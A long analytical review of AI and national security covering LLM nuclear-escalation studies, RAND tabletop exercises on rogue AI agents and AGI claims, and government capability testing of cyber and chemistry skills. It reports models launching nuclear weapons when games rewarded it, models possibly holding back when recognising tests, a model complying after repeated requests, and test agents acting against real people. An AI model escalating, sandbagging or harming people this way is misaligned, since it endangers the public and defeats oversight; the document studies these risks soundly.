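Two other studies tested GPT-5.2 on nuclear decisions, and it behaved very differently in each. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to advise governments in 151 scenarios. In 76 of these, a nuclear-armed state could avoid escalation, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, and threatening to use them in 8 to 22%, depending on the model.

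In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested nine models as advisers in an invented board game. They advised a country with nuclear weapons against an opponent that had none. Touchent fixed the first nine rounds in advance, so the models made only the final decision. The models read that their leaders expected to win and that a nuclear launch would bring certain victory without retaliation. The prompt mentioned neither civilians nor ethics. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs, even when their country was already winning easily.

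| Experiment | GPT-5.2's situation | How often it chose or used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser choosing from five responses to a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Leader facing another nuclear power | One of four games against other models |
| Payne, with a deadline | Leader facing another nuclear power | All eight games against other models |
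| Touchent | Adviser in a game whose opponent cannot retaliate | 93 to 100% of runs |

The figures are not directly comparable, since each of Payne's games involved many decisions, but that alone can't explain so wide a range. In Touchent's game, launching guaranteed victory. Payne's rules rewarded escalation less directly, and Jensen and colleagues gave no score. GPT-5.2 may therefore have been responding mainly to what each experiment rewarded, so calling it aggressive or peaceful means little without describing the situation.

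### Wording and chance

Small changes in wording sometimes had large effects. In Touchent's game, when its country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. With an added instruction in the English prompt to write all its analysis in English, the model launched in 93% of runs. Changing "English" to "Japanese" in that instruction lowered the rate to 37%.

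Touchent suggests that Japanese text carries stronger associations with the human cost of nuclear weapons, but nobody outside the companies can inspect the training data to check. Each figure comes from only 30 runs, and models that nearly always launched in English also nearly always launched in Japanese. Still, an instruction unrelated to strategy more than doubled one model's launch rate. A military user could easily add a similar line without expecting it to matter.

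Jensen and colleagues found smaller effects when they added sentences about a risk to the state's survival and the possibility of a nuclear strike. The share of nuclear threats and strikes rose by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek's model and about 4 points for GPT-5.2. It did not change significantly for five of the eight models.

Which country the models advised mattered more. On average, they recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. The difference may reflect the countries' nuclear policies rather than prejudice. In a sample of answers about China, for example, a quarter mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

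Chance also affected the advice. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times and changed only the order of the options. All five answers agreed for 43% of the escalation questions. In 24% of cases, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear option in others. Two officers could therefore ask the same model the same question and receive very different advice. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on these questions but also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers, so consistency does not make a model safe.

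### Do the models know it is a game?

Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. At least some models therefore respond differently to an obvious game than to a direct question. Payne's prompts also contained clues that the scenario was a game, such as mining permits that would expire "in 15 turns". A model that recognises a game may play to win, so its readiness to use nuclear weapons might be weak evidence of how it would advise a government in a real crisis.

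A model that thinks researchers are testing its safety might instead be more restrained than in ordinary use. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) suggests, in its title, that the context of a test can change models' judgements about war. Alignment here means whether an AI system behaves as its makers intend. The experts in the US-China study also knew that their crisis was invented, as do officials in tabletop exercises. Comparing models with people in the same game is therefore reasonable, even if both would behave differently in a real war.

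Payne addresses a related criticism, that the Cold War setting led the models to imitate what they had read about that period. Payne answers that some historical background is useful, because the models learned about strategy from human writing, and that each model played both countries, with behaviour depending more on which model was playing than on which country it played. Payne also points out that the same scenario could end very differently. In the alliance crisis, a game between Claude and Gemini reached nuclear threats against cities, while GPT-5.2 playing itself never went beyond nuclear warnings.

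This is good evidence that the models differ in how readily they escalate. But the setting and scoring rule could have made all of them more aggressive. Researchers could test this by running the same games with a rule that penalised both sides heavily for any nuclear use.

Payne accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions and expected newer models to replace those in the study soon, which they have. There is some evidence that the differences between companies' models can last. In an earlier study of simple games of cooperation and betrayal, Payne and a colleague found that Google's models were ruthless, OpenAI's were cooperative and Anthropic's were flexible. That study used the previous generation of models, and a change in training could remove the pattern.

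Payne thinks simulations could help analysts study crises, but only if researchers first check how closely the models match human reasoning. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) makes this comparison by giving models the same briefings and choices as people in training exercises. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) does not claim that models behave as leaders or states would.

This check is hardest for nuclear war. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and many scholars attribute this partly to a taboo against doing so. The models showed little sign of the taboo. Payne suggests that they may lack the fear that restrains human leaders. The taboo may also be weaker than it seems, and no crisis may yet have been severe enough to break it. Games between language models cannot show which explanation is right.

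### From simulated leaders to real advisers

Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of them. But armed forces use AI for analysis and decision support, so a model could influence a crisis through the options it gives officers. Jensen and colleagues worry that models that readily suggest nuclear threats could make such threats seem more normal.

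A real adviser would not have to choose from a fixed list. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 19% of escalation answers and 39% of other answers. The alternatives they proposed usually combined the listed options or added conditions to them, and only one of the 40 included a nuclear element. In arms control, all 14 alternatives were forms of conditional cooperation. The main test, which offered only "cooperate" and "do not cooperate", may therefore have made some models look more hostile to arms control than they were.

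Jensen and colleagues want future experiments to include people who work with the models. If a model's suggestions include a nuclear threat, an officer might reject it at once or take it more seriously because the model suggested it. Jensen and colleagues also recommend testing each system as its users have set it up, with its instructions, documents and tools, because any of these could change its advice.

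## Exercises with officials and experts

In a tabletop exercise, people discuss an invented crisis and decide how to respond to it. Analysts use these exercises, and other games, when they have no past case to study. Yuna Wong, a game designer interviewed in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), explains why by citing the economist Thomas Schelling's remark that people, however intelligent, can't list the things that have not occurred to them. A game puts players in a situation somebody else thought up, among colleagues who notice different things, so they may run into a problem that none of them would have listed.

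The kind of game determines what people can learn from it. An article in War on the Rocks separates analytic games, which researchers design like experiments and run many times to test a hypothesis, from games for teaching or exploring. Most games about advanced AI are exploratory. Exploration suits a subject where nobody yet knows which factors matter most, but it mainly produces ideas rather than measurements.

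### Escalation at machine speed

RAND described one such game in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). It was set in a future where China dominated its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and everyone had AI and autonomous weapons. The designers wanted to know whether a conflict could escalate at machine speed if machines made decisions at that speed. In the game it did, and the speed of the autonomous systems caused escalation that no player intended. Wong recalls that people could not manage it.

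The fighting spread until people died, though the designers had wondered whether robots might just destroy each other while nobody much cared. Wong says the first deaths "really raised the temperature". This fits RAND's finding that crewed weapons may deter an opponent better than uncrewed ones. Players also changed how much autonomy they gave their weapons to show resolve. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at interpreting such signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

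The weapons were imaginary, so their behaviour depended on assumptions about how such weapons would act. The game shows one way a conflict could get out of control, but it can't show how often that would happen. The later experiments in which language models played national leaders at least tested real AI systems, although they measured the models' choices, not how fast events moved.

### Rehearsing the day after

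RAND adapted a format about three decades old for its exercises on AGI. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) traces the format's name to *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about the aftermath of a nuclear war. RAND first applied the method to subjects such as the spread of nuclear weapons. According to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, RAND then ran six exercises between January and June 1995, revising the scenario as it went. In the scenario, Iran threatened Saudi Arabia in a conflict fought partly through computer networks.

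Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain the reasoning behind the AGI version in *Infinite Potential*. They doubt the US government will deal with the effects of AGI mainly by making policy in advance, because those effects could be very large and are hard to foresee. They think policy is more likely to develop through crises, and that a government can prepare for a crisis it can't predict.

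An exercise lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 participants, who do not need to prepare. They play the principals of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president on security, while a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present. In the first turn, an expert briefs the participants, and they discuss what they want to achieve and how. In the second turn, the crisis usually gets worse, and afterwards they look back at their first decisions. Note-takers record which questions the decisions depended on, which capabilities the participants wished they had, and which plans (RAND calls them playbooks) they lacked.

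Because the format is light, RAND can repeat a scenario with many groups. Girven, who works on the project, wrote in October 2025 that the team had run 52 exercises using nine scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 player hours. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations.

### An attack of unknown origin

Smith and colleagues report on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. American intelligence agencies don't know who is responsible.

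The participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was behind the attack, they saw it as an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If the attackers were terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If an AI had acted by itself, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before it spread. Retaliating against China is nearly incompatible with working closely with it, since a country that has just mobilised against China will find it hard to ask for its help a few days later. A wrong guess in the first week could therefore leave the United States without the partner it needed most.

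Participants found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the cyber defences of military communications and critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be infected, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But worry and uncertainty about further attacks also pushed them towards more aggressive and disruptive action.

In the second turn, set a week later, investigators have confirmed that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, and nobody knows their goals. All four groups looked for a way to attack the agents but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area. All four also wanted to cooperate with China and thought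 a private channel for discussing a rogue AI should exist before anyone needed it.

The list of things they lacked was long:

- A way to shut down selected machines. Participants did not know which machines were most at risk or whether the government could switch them off. Private companies own them, and many may come from abroad. Lacking anything better, they started from the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors.
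- People who could analyse an unfamiliar AI quickly. Participants wanted to capture copies of the agents, find out who had made them, and establish whether the attack was deliberate. Many pointed out that the necessary talent works mostly in private companies.
- Backups for essential services such as finance, food and health care. One group added that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks, so officials might be unable to reach the companies and allies whose help they needed.
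- Rules of engagement for an opponent that is not a person, a group or a state.
- A plan for talking to the public. The two groups that discussed this disagreed about what to tell people. Some participants thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck systems needed for the recovery.

In every run, some participants also wanted a plan to continue AI research during the attack, because they expected to need AI to defend against AI. Such a plan would be hard to reconcile with isolating data centres, and officials would have to decide in advance which computers to protect for that research.

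### Judging a claim of AGI

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the Two Moonshots scenario, which RAND ran six times. No attack has taken place in the scenario. Participants first learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company asks for government support, claiming that its own system has reached AGI.

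The participants had to decide whether to believe either claim. The company had an obvious interest in being believed, and the Chinese timetable assumed technical progress that few officials could assess. They also had to judge whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who expected a lasting advantage favoured aggressive action, fast enough that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. They also took more seriously options that might help American AI but make relations with China less stable. Those more worried about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

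Deterrence theorists disagree about the same questions. Participants already disagreed when they arrived, and two hours of discussion could not settle the matter because the scenario contained no new evidence about whether a lead in AGI would last. The exercise does show how directly a belief about first-mover advantage leads to a recommendation to the president, so an official who holds that belief on weak grounds could do a lot of damage.

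Participants found it easier to suggest practical help for American companies. They often proposed more investment and looser energy regulation, and some considered giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data. They also wanted a standing framework for dealings between the government and AI developers, and enough expertise inside government to check developers' claims.

### Pandemics and a national champion

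RAND published results from a third scenario, Viral Uplift, in April 2026. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, a virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. Participants debated whether AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally, and whether governments should restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. This is a sensible choice, partly because these measures would also help against a natural pandemic, so their value does not depend on who is right in these debates.

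*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises held in Germany, the Netherlands and France using the Day After method. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. Each session had 15 to 20 senior officials playing members of a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so any action against the company meant admitting a failure and harming a strategic asset. The government also could not reliably assess the model independently, so it had to rely on what the developer chose to tell it.

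In the second turn, another developer released a model that anyone could download, with the same abilities and few safeguards, so pressuring the first company became much less useful. The officials argued at length about whether they were in a national crisis, and wanted governments to agree in advance on thresholds for deciding this. In Robot Insurgency, 26 deaths and failing power systems had made the emergency obvious. A gradual rise in cybercrime has no single event that marks it as an emergency, and a government could reasonably treat each week's attacks as routine.

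### Thirty possible futures

Canadian officials imagined several futures instead of deciding what to do in one crisis. On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, and the Privy Council Office, a department of the Canadian government, brought about 30 people to a one-day workshop in Ottawa, including security officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry. According to Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios*, the organisers constructed the futures by combining five rates of progress in AI up to 2030, two levels of human control and three possibilities for the number of leading developers, which gives 30 combinations.

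The workshop considered five of these: AI that has stalled, advanced AI that falls short of AGI, several superintelligent systems under human control, one superintelligent system under human control, and superintelligence that nobody controls. The organisers favoured extreme futures because governments tend to neglect them. They included controllable superintelligence, which they think is very unlikely in so short a time, because some companies and policymakers are counting on it. The selection therefore does not indicate how likely each future is. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5% chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible to have no plans.

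Cass-Beggs and da Mota divide the possible responses into "no regrets" policies, which would help in most or all of the futures, and "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one. The first group includes protecting whistleblowers and monitoring AI incidents, and the second includes an ability to prevent anyone in the world from creating superintelligence. Governments would normally carry out the first group and keep the second in reserve, but Cass-Beggs and da Mota think governments may need to implement both as soon as possible, at what they consider a relatively modest cost.

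This is hard to accept for the whole list, because some of the bets conflict. If AI stalls, the recommended bet is to speed up its adoption by removing regulatory obstacles. If AI advances to just short of AGI, one of the bets is an international limit on how far societies automate. A government could prepare for both futures, but it would need some view of which was more likely before acting.

### What recurs

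Attribution, or finding out who was responsible, was the dominant problem only in Robot Insurgency, but the other exercises raised similar problems. Participants in Two Moonshots could not tell whether a company had really built AGI, and the European officials could not tell how dangerous FlowGPT was. In each case, the preferred response depended on a technical fact that the government could not quickly establish.

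The shortage of technical staff and the absence of plans came up in almost every exercise. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) also recommends that the US government expand its pool of AI expertise and continue to run wargames. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of it comes from one organisation using one method. The Ottawa workshop is somewhat more independent, and its proposals also include emergency response protocols and monitoring of AI incidents.

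Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) looked for patterns in 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a separate game about the future of AI that facilitators had run over four years. They found that races to develop AI were destabilising, that international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe, and that the interests of companies and countries were hard to align. The European officials had this last problem with FlowGPT. However, the patterns come from the facilitators' own experience of the game, and the rules its designers wrote may have shaped them.

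The findings about missing staff and missing plans are probably the most trustworthy, because anyone with access can check them outside the game. A ministry can count its staff who understand AI models and search its files for a plan to shut down infected machines. There is no similar check on how the game portrays the rogue AI.

### The limits of invented crises

RAND's designers wrote both the threat in Robot Insurgency and its solution. A week into the crisis, the briefing told participants who was behind it. Real investigators might take months to identify who was responsible, or never agree, so the exercise shows why attribution matters but not whether it is possible. The method also tends to produce long lists of gaps. Note-takers looked for missing capabilities and plans, including ones the discussion only implied, and would probably have found some in almost any scenario.

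RAND ran Robot Insurgency with four small groups, for a total of 50 participants, including 17 current or former government officials and 33 analysts. In one group, 9 of the 12 were junior analysts. RAND looked for people with relevant experience or an interest in AI, partly through recommendations, rather than choosing participants at random. It also made small changes to the scenario between runs. Four groups would be few even if they had been chosen at random. If only half of all possible groups would raise a certain point, all four would still raise it about 6% of the time (0.5⁴).

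Counting how many groups raised a point may be the wrong way to use these exercises. Only one of the four groups noticed that the AI agents might have taken over the communications needed to organise a response, and that may be the most useful idea in the report. If Schelling was right that games help people find ideas they would not have thought of alone, an idea can be useful even if only one group has it.

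Participants also face no consequences. They can recommend confronting China without fear of being blamed for a war, and a two-hour exercise doesn't exhaust them as a real crisis would. Nobody plays China, so participants who want Beijing's cooperation never have to respond to a refusal. The exercises are therefore a poor guide to what officials would do in a real crisis, though a better one to what they would ask for in the first meeting.

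People can also mistake a vivid scenario for evidence that it will happen. In October, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that AI companies were preparing for the aftermath of a catastrophe. According to Lawson's account of the article, the companies think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water, and they expect it within 6 to 12 months. Lawson objects that news media treat such scenarios as evidence of the threat, and that companies can use them as marketing aimed at Congress.

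Lawson's best example is another RAND exercise, published in 1996, in which Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. The United States is now at war with Iran, and Lawson writes that cyberattacks have so far been Iran's least effective response. One exercise that poorly matched later events does not discredit the method, whose goal, as Girven puts it, is "not prediction but preparedness". But preparation costs money, and a government that can't prepare for everything needs other evidence of which threats are likely, such as tests of what AI models can do and the real break-ins by AI agents in 2026.

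Smith and colleagues plan to make future runs more informative by varying the resources participants have. Some groups might have a tool that quickly identifies the attacker, or better-protected infrastructure. If their decisions clearly differed from those of groups without such help, RAND would learn which investment matters most. To be confident, RAND would need far more than four runs and would have to stop adjusting the scenario between them.

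## Capability tests and trend lines as warning

A capability test examines an AI that exists, whereas exercises begin with an imagined one. Testers give a model a task, such as breaking into a practice network, and record how often it succeeds, how long it takes and what it costs. If they test before release, the developer can still delay the model or add safeguards. Testing after release is too late for that, but it can show hospitals and armed forces what attackers will soon be able to do.

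### Who tests the models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the cyber abilities of leading models for the British government since 2023. Its American counterpart, part of the standards agency NIST, began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

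American arrangements are unsettled in other ways too. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the White House had completed a voluntary framework for testing American models. The White House did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), so outsiders can't judge what a good result means. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a plan to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House.

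Developers usually test a model first and have the fullest access to it. OpenAI evaluated GPT-6 Astra's alignment before letting its own staff use it. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model to reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyber risk, so OpenAI delayed public access. The Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi explains that a model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without step-by-step human guidance.

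Testing one company's model also shows what other models will be able to do later. Most leading models are closed, so the developer keeps the files and can monitor or ban users, but anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight model of June 2026, China's GLM-5.2, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI regards this gap as time for defenders to prepare.

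In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported a similar delay. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that became downloadable in November, matched a closed Anthropic model from June. One reason for such short delays is distillation, in which developers train a cheaper model to imitate a stronger one's answers. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, notes that this works even when the stronger model is closed, because developers need only its answers.

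### Cyber operations

AISI tests whether models can carry out whole attacks on simulated company networks, called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers and requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on a much harder range, with stronger security and no route that its designers had deliberately left open.

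| Range | Model | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI and a security firm spent five months building the cyber range Zero Energy, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was 15.4 hours and it cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. AISI's chief executive wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

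AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. The result is therefore a poor guide to what a member of the public could do to a real company. A hostile state could train its own model without safeguards, but it would still have to get past the security teams. Twelve successes in 12 runs also don't prove that the model always succeeds, since a model with a 78% success rate would do the same about one time in 20.

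A tester who had seen only GPT-5.6 Sol's complete failure might have thought Zero Energy would be safe for years. But completion rates can rise suddenly when attacks are long. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model cannot retry a failed one. If the model gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes 3% of attacks, but at 99% per step it completes 72%. Counting completed steps, as AISI does on The Last Ones, can reveal progress earlier than counting completed attacks.

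Tests at several levels of difficulty help for the same reason. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved a challenge at the top level, "Elite", so testers still had some room to measure improvement.

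Britain's National Cyber Security Centre treated the Zero Energy result as a warning. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) said AI's progress had changed the risks for all organisations. If downloadable models continue to trail by four to seven months, one could match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. A company has time to fix its passwords and install updates before then, but probably not to replace an old control system in a power station.

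### Help with chemical and biological weapons

Cyber testers can let a model carry out a complete attack on a practice network, but nobody can responsibly run the equivalent test with a biological weapon, so researchers test parts of the necessary knowledge and skill. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models first matched PhD-level experts on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024 and later exceeded them by up to 60%. It also found that models did better than the experts at writing laboratory protocols and solving problems in experiments.

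Defence analysts are more interested in how much such a model could help a nonexpert, which researchers call "uplift". In October 2026, Scale AI and the American testing centre introduced DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve peaceful or harmful purposes. Scale tested roughly 30 leading models on it. They generally answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best reached 67%.

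FedScoop reports that the models often differed from experts on how dangerous a question was, and usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use. They were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. The published scores measure uplift only indirectly, because they come from models answering questions rather than from beginners using the answers.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with either language models and the internet or the internet alone. The tasks were harmless but resembled parts of the work needed to produce a virus. The core series of tasks was completed by 5.2% of those with AI, compared with 6.6% of those without it. These percentages represent about four and five people, far too few to rule out a modest benefit, and the AI group did somewhat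 better on most individual tasks.

Together these results suggest that knowledge has become a weaker barrier than practical skill. The expert comparison doesn't prove that amateurs can build weapons. The trial doesn't rule it out either, because it used models from mid-2025, and today's models may be better at guiding a beginner through a failed experiment.

### What an analyst in 2015 would have forecast

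A series of tests can show how fast AI is improving, and an analyst can extend the trend. The analyst of 2010 or 2015 whom Generous and colleagues imagined would have gone wrong by doing this for protein structures, new materials and weather modelling.

FourCastNet, an AI weather model described in 2022, was reported to be 45,000 times as fast as traditional simulation, a gain of about 15.5 doublings. If computer speed doubled every 18 months, achieving the same gain through faster computers alone would have taken about 23 years, until 2045.

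Generous and colleagues chose weather because the simulations behind conventional and nuclear weapons are similarly complex. But FourCastNet learned from decades of weather records, and no such records exist for nuclear explosions. A weapons laboratory could train a model on its own simulations, but the model would also learn the simulations' errors. The 23-year gain came in a field with plentiful data, so a weapons designer might gain much less.

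The straight-line forecast for protein structure prediction gains about 0.8 percentage points a year and reaches 80% accuracy in about 2075. An analyst who assumed compound growth instead would have forecast about 2040. The forecasts differ by 35 years because they use different curves, and both are far too late, since AlphaFold made its breakthrough in 2020.

The materials example is the weakest. The figure of 160 years' progress counts every compound on the AI's list. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024) and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known compounds, and others contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. They also objected to the word "materials", because nobody had shown that the compounds had any function.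 The search saved 16 years if one in ten of the compounds is a real advance, and less than two years if one in a hundred is.

AISI has tried forecasting from a trend in AI cyber capability, and the results support the paper's general point. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the length of task a model can complete with an 80% success rate, based on how long the task takes a human expert. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, the figure was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the task length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months.

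Over seven months, 16 minutes would grow to 29 at the slower rate and 45 at the faster one. But Claude Mythos Preview, which AISI tested in April, completed every attempt at all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more. Sonnet 4.5 was not the best cyber model of its time, so the comparison slightly exaggerates the jump, and six tasks are a small sample. Even so, a defence plan based on either trend would have been out of date within months. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so AISI needs harder tasks to measure the limits of the newest models.

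### AI mathematics and military secrets

Generous and colleagues gave codebreaking as their main example of a field where cheap checking favours mass attempts by AI. If a thousand attempts cost $300, the million dollars they allow for one promising human idea buys more than three million attempts. AI could then match the experts even if each attempt were three million times less likely to succeed than an expert's idea. This assumes that the attempts really differ, because trying many versions of one bad idea doesn't improve the chance of success.

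AI has since solved problems in neighbouring fields that people had failed to solve for decades. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. In November 2026, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, was found with AI.

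Codebreakers did not need to wait for that proof, because they could always have tried a method that assumed the hypothesis was true and seen whether it worked. The proof may still sound alarming because much encryption depends on how hard it is to split a large number into its prime factors.

Theoretical computer science offers a more relevant warning. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two widely used assumptions about how much work certain problems require, starting from a proof by an internal Anthropic model. One of the problems is to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Theorists had assumed that the work must grow roughly with the square of the list's length, but the new method lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. For a billion numbers, this reduces the work by less than 2%, even if the new method adds no overhead.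 The practical gain is negligible, but encryption also relies on assumptions that no fast method exists for certain problems, and the main evidence for those assumptions is that nobody has found one.

AI has also broken real codes, but only old ones. AFP's *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) describes an engineer who took six hours to decipher an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals using GPT-6 Astra. People designed such ciphers for use by hand, whereas modern encryption has to withstand computers. None of these results breaks it, and there may be no fast factoring method for AI to find.

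Governments should nevertheless be less confident about how long their secrets will last. Pruet and colleagues compare the threat from AI with that from quantum computers. A mathematician published a quantum method for breaking common encryption in 1994, and the machines to run it were still under development two decades later, so governments had time to begin replacing the encryption. If AI found a method that runs on ordinary computers, governments might get no such notice. Rivals can also store intercepted messages today and read them after a breakthrough, which matters for information that has to stay secret for 50 or 75 years. The replacement encryption relies on mathematical assumptions that AI could attack too.

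Tracking published mathematics also gives no warning of a method that its discoverers keep secret. Researchers at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography years before anyone described it openly, and kept it secret. A codebreaking breakthrough would mainly expose messages and stored files, not a war plan that exists only on paper.

### What tests can miss

Testers check models for skill in network attacks and chemistry because people already fear those abilities, but they might never think to test for the ability behind a fundamental surprise. Pruet and colleagues add that testing finished models gives little warning by itself, because governments need to know what the next models will do.

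A failed test also does not prove that a model lacks an ability. For its trend line, AISI allows each model 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) per task. On its cyber ranges it allows up to 100 million, and it thinks performance would probably keep improving beyond that. A 100-million-token run cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's earlier models, and a hostile state could easily spend thousands of times as much. A model might also recognise a test and hold back. Some models refuse the task, although DeepSeek V4-Pro complied when AISI repeated the request a few times.

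Tests can also overstate a model's capability. If the questions have circulated widely, the model may have learned the answers during training. Scale keeps the DualChem questions private for this reason.

Testing models that are good at hacking is risky. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents acted against real people during one of them. The institute had resumed most of its testing by October. Tighter limits on internet access make the tests safer but less like a real attack, so the results may be less informative.

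Even an accurate test measures only what a model can do, not how well armed forces can use it. Elbaum argues that a military advantage requires access to the best models, but that forces must also integrate, test and deploy them. Elbaum wants the Pentagon to place liaison officers inside AI companies to learn of new abilities before release, which would give earlier warning than outside tests. But Elbaum also wants the Pentagon to have exclusive access for a time, which could keep a useful model from the hospitals and power companies that need it to find their own weaknesses.

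### Looking for a rival's secret project

Outside testers can examine only the models they can obtain. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint British and American test of a Chinese model that its developer had offered to the public. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models at attacking software. The result shows little about models that Chinese intelligence agencies may have developed in secret. Western agencies would have to find such models before they could test them.

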